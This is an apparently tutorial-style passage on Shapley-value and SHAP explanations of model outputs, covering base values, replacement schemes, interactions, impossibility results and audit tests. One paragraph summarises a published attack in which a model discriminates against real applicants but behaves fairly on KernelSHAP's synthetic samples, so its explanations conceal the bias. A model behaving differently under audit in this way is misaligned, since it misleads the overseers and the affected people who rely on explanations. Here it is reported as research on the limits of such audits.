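Chen and Guo prove that a word's contribution can't be negative if using the word instead of its replacement never lowers the score, whatever the other words are. This follows because the contribution is an average of score changes that are all at least zero. But a positive contribution doesn't show that the word raises the score in every context.

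### Starting from an empty prompt

For a model of loan applicants, the average prediction is a natural base value because it is what one would expect for an unknown applicant. An empty prompt is a single unusual input rather than an average of prompts, and the model's response to it may have little to do with the task.

Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction to classify a review as positive or negative, followed by the review. We explain the probability that the model answers "positive".

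| Shown to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.50 |
| Review | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Without the instruction, the prompt doesn't specify a classification task. The instruction contributes (0.50 + 0.90)/2 = 0.70 and the review contributes (0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.20. The instruction gets most of the credit for "positive", although it would have received similar credit for "negative" if the review had been unfavorable.

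If the instruction stays in every coalition, the base value is 0.50 and the review contributes 0.40. This explanation is usually more useful, which is why the question stayed in the prompt throughout the Nobel example. Using a reference case, such as PRISM's 40-year-old man, also avoids the empty prompt, but the contributions then measure the difference from that case.

### Replacing inputs independently or conditionally

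An explanation that averages over possible replacements can draw them independently of the inputs that remain visible or conditionally on them. Suppose we hide "France" in "The capital of France is Paris". Independent replacement might insert any country, while conditional replacement would nearly always put "France" back because "Paris" is still there. Kim and colleagues' sampling is conditional, since BERT predicts hidden words from the rest of the sentence. This sampling is harder to use for Shapley values, which need coalitions with most words hidden. BERT was trained with only part of each text hidden, and Kim and colleagues warn that its suggestions may get worse when too many words are missing.

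The two approaches give the same value function when the inputs are statistically independent, but generally not otherwise. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that both have serious drawbacks. Conditional replacement can give credit to an input that the model ignores. For example, if a lending model uses income but not postcode, knowing the postcode still changes the expected income and therefore the expected prediction. Some researchers welcome this because it exposes proxies, while others consider it a paradox.

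Independent replacement never credits an input that the model ignores, but it can create impossible cases. If one column of a table is always the product of two others, replacing it independently breaks that rule, and the model must extrapolate to data unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. A model discriminates against real applicants but treats the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates fairly, so its explanations don't reveal the discrimination, even though their totals can still be exact. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP estimates them as if the inputs were independent, so the software usually calculates the independent version.

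Redundant inputs cause another problem for conditional replacement. In the loan example, A contributes 0.30 and B contributes 0.20. Suppose we add an input C that always has the same value as B. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A's contribution rises to 0.333, while B and C get 0.083 each, or 0.167 together. The predictions haven't changed and the total is still 0.50, but A looks more important because B appears twice. The same happens with deletion if a prompt states a fact twice and either mention is enough.

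One proposed solution is to use only orders in which causes come before their effects. The sum stays exact because it is exact for every order, but this approach requires knowing what causes what.

### "Not" and "good"

Even with a good value function, one number per input can't show how inputs interact. Suppose a model scores sentiment from −1 to 1 and gives these results.

| Words shown | Model 1 | Model 2 |
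|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Not" | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| "Good" | +0.7 | 0 |
| "Not good" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contribution of "not" | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contribution of "good" | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, "good" raises the score by 0.7 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.7 when it is added second, so its average contribution is zero. The second model's score does not depend on "good". The two models' explanations are identical, but deleting "good" from the full phrase changes the first model's score from −0.8 to −0.1 and leaves the second model's unchanged.

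Shapley's rule splits an interaction, which Forré and Jansma call a synergy, equally among the inputs involved. In the first model, "good" has an effect of +0.7, but its half of the pair's −1.4 interaction cancels that effect, leaving a Shapley value of 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values alone aren't enough to tell whether a model has interactions.

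Interaction indices report these effects separately. Here the explanation would be −0.1 for "not", +0.7 for "good" and −1.4 for the pair, which again add up to −0.8. This shows that "good" is positive on its own and that combining it with "not" reverses its effect.

Chen and Guo asked a language model which industry a company belongs to, and their results for the phrase "AI lending marketplace" show the same kind of effect in a real model. The probability of finance was 16% with neither "AI" nor "lending", 3% with "AI", 82% with "lending" and 33% with both. The Shapley values are −31 points for "AI" and +48 for "lending". Separating the interaction gives −13 for "AI", +66 for "lending" and −36 for the pair. "AI" therefore lowers the probability of finance by 49 points when "lending" is present, compared with 13 points when it is absent.

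Several interaction indices exist, including Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap, and Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values. With independent replacement, these three agree if the model has no interactions larger than those they include. Otherwise, they can distribute the larger interactions differently.

Reporting every interaction soon becomes impractical. A text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Interactions among many features are also hard to measure when the value function is an average over samples. In a simulation, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one would have needed a prohibitive number of samples.

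### Do contributions answer the questions people ask?

Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values don't match what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. A Shapley explanation compares the output with the base value, but this may be an average that no actual case produces and that nobody had in mind.

One reply is to choose the comparison deliberately. A baseline text sets the alternative input, and the log-ratio of the probabilities of two answers, such as Röntgen and Curie, sets the alternative output. But Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a Shapley value averages many marginal contributions, and only one of them is the effect of changing that input in the actual case.

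People also want to know how to get a better result. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, so the input contributes +2. A score of 2 is already the highest possible, but this person might conclude from the positive contribution that raising x would help.

Their example of a model that multiplies its inputs raises a different concern. If the inputs are independent and average zero, every coalition except the full one has a value of zero, so all inputs get equal contributions, even if one is 10 and another is 0.1. The equal split is reasonable if we ask which inputs were needed for the product, since removing any input reduces it to zero, but it doesn't show which input is unusually large.

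Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. Explanations that fit what people already believe are especially easy to accept. For a sentence about Tesla, Chen and Guo find contributions of +0.12 for "gross margin" and +0.04 for "earnings", and attribute the difference to the company's rapid growth. They may be right, but the difference could also come from replacing "gross margin" with "figure" and "earnings" with "item".

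### Can contributions predict the effect of a change?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the contributions add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. This is local accuracy with that average as the base value.
- Linear: if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own function.

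SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual case.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the contributions and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one input, for example whether a slightly higher income raises or lowers the chance of a loan. It applies under two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline distribution must lie nearby but outside the small range in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow two linear pieces outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet this second condition.

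Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the contributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Formally,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed chances of recognising each of the two possible responses. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both.

The proof relies on the base value, which is the model's average output. If a model has only one input, that input's contribution is the output minus this average. Changing the model far from the current case changes the average without affecting how the model behaves nearby. For example, two models could both output 0.6 for an income of $50,000 and 0.4 on average, so income contributes +0.2 in each. Yet around $50,000, one model's output could rise with income while the other's falls.

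This worst-case result doesn't show how common such models are in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the contributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

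The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose contributions reveal the effect of a change. It also doesn't apply directly to a word that is either shown or hidden, which has only two states. But the two models of "not good" show that the same problem can arise with text.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the question of interest directly. To find out whether an input matters, one can change it at random n times and see whether the output moves. The chance of detecting an effect is at least

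1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change to the input, ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, and L limits how steep the model can be. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. Testing ten inputs together under similar conditions takes about 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### A narrower question

Shapley values are best defended as a way to divide the difference between the model's output and the base value among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For a fixed value function, exact Shapley values give this division correctly by definition, but they are misleading when someone takes them to measure something else.

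This distinction also helps interpret the results in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and nonzero for irrelevant ones. Suppose an alarm sounds if it detects smoke or heat, each of which is independently present half of the time. If there is smoke but no heat, the smoke alone guarantees the alarm, so the absence of heat is irrelevant. The base value is 0.75, and the contributions are +0.375 for smoke and −0.125 for the absence of heat. The second contribution is negative because learning that there is no heat makes an alarm less likely if one doesn't yet know about the smoke.

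For one class of models, contributions reveal much more. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each input:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values recover these curves exactly, apart from a constant shift. This holds for independent replacement even when the inputs are correlated, and for conditional replacement when the inputs are independent. In one test on census data, KernelSHAP's estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

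Tracing a curve requires contributions from several cases. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the contributions at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are 1.75, 2 and 1.75. Together they show that the score peaks at x = 1, which the +2 alone could not show.

Language models are unlikely to qualify, because the effect of a word depends so much on the words around it. Explanations of their outputs can still suggest what to test. Chen and Guo examined why a model classified a hedge fund as a technology company. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed +50 percentage points to that label, while "quantitative investment management" contributed −9 and "trading strategies" +2. They concluded that the model is relatively insensitive to some financial terms. The small contributions are a good reason to suspect this, but replacing those phrases in the full text would be a better test.

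### Tests that go beyond the sum

Removal tests check whether the words with the highest contributions affect the output. The audit of System 1 models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text, used two such tests. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the original answer after deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, so a lower value is better.

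On 100 texts and six models, KernelSHAP clearly beat leave-one-out. But LIME, which fits an additive model without requiring it to match the full output, had slightly higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP. So local accuracy gave KernelSHAP no visible advantage in finding influential words.

Removal tests also have to leave words out, so they have their own value-function problem. An explanation based on deletion may do well in a deletion test simply because both use deletion. Kim and colleagues' test instead replaces words with BERT's suggestions, but this could favour their own method, which also uses BERT.

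Another approach is to compare explanations with the words that should matter. The audit used invented medical notes with known warning signs and some distracting details. In one note, a man has sudden facial droop and slurred speech. The last sentence, meant as a distraction, says he arrived by ambulance because a relative insisted. The model gave a 98.7% probability that he needed immediate care.

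| Method | Five highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| KernelSHAP, probability | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

The symptoms support the same answer, so removing any single word changes the probability by less than one percentage point, and leave-one-out selects irrelevant words. The paper says the methods that use coalitions rank the three main stroke words first, but one of them, KernelSHAP on the probability scale, ranks "ambulance" second.

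That ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because the notes show which words a doctor should consider, not which words the model used. If the model relied on "ambulance", a correct explanation has to include it. The two standards can favor different methods. For one small model, 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from the sentences with warning signs, compared with 48% for KernelSHAP, even though leave-one-out did worse on the removal tests.

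Planted rules come closer to testing what the model does. The audit added instructions to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained code words such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Some rules required two words together, while others required only one of several. Without the rule, the probability of an emergency was below 2%, so if a model follows the rule, the researcher knows which words caused the change and how they interact. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, log-odds more reliably identified interactions between words that could each trigger the rule alone. Probabilities were better when the rule required both words. Checking for an exact sum on either scale would not have revealed this difference.
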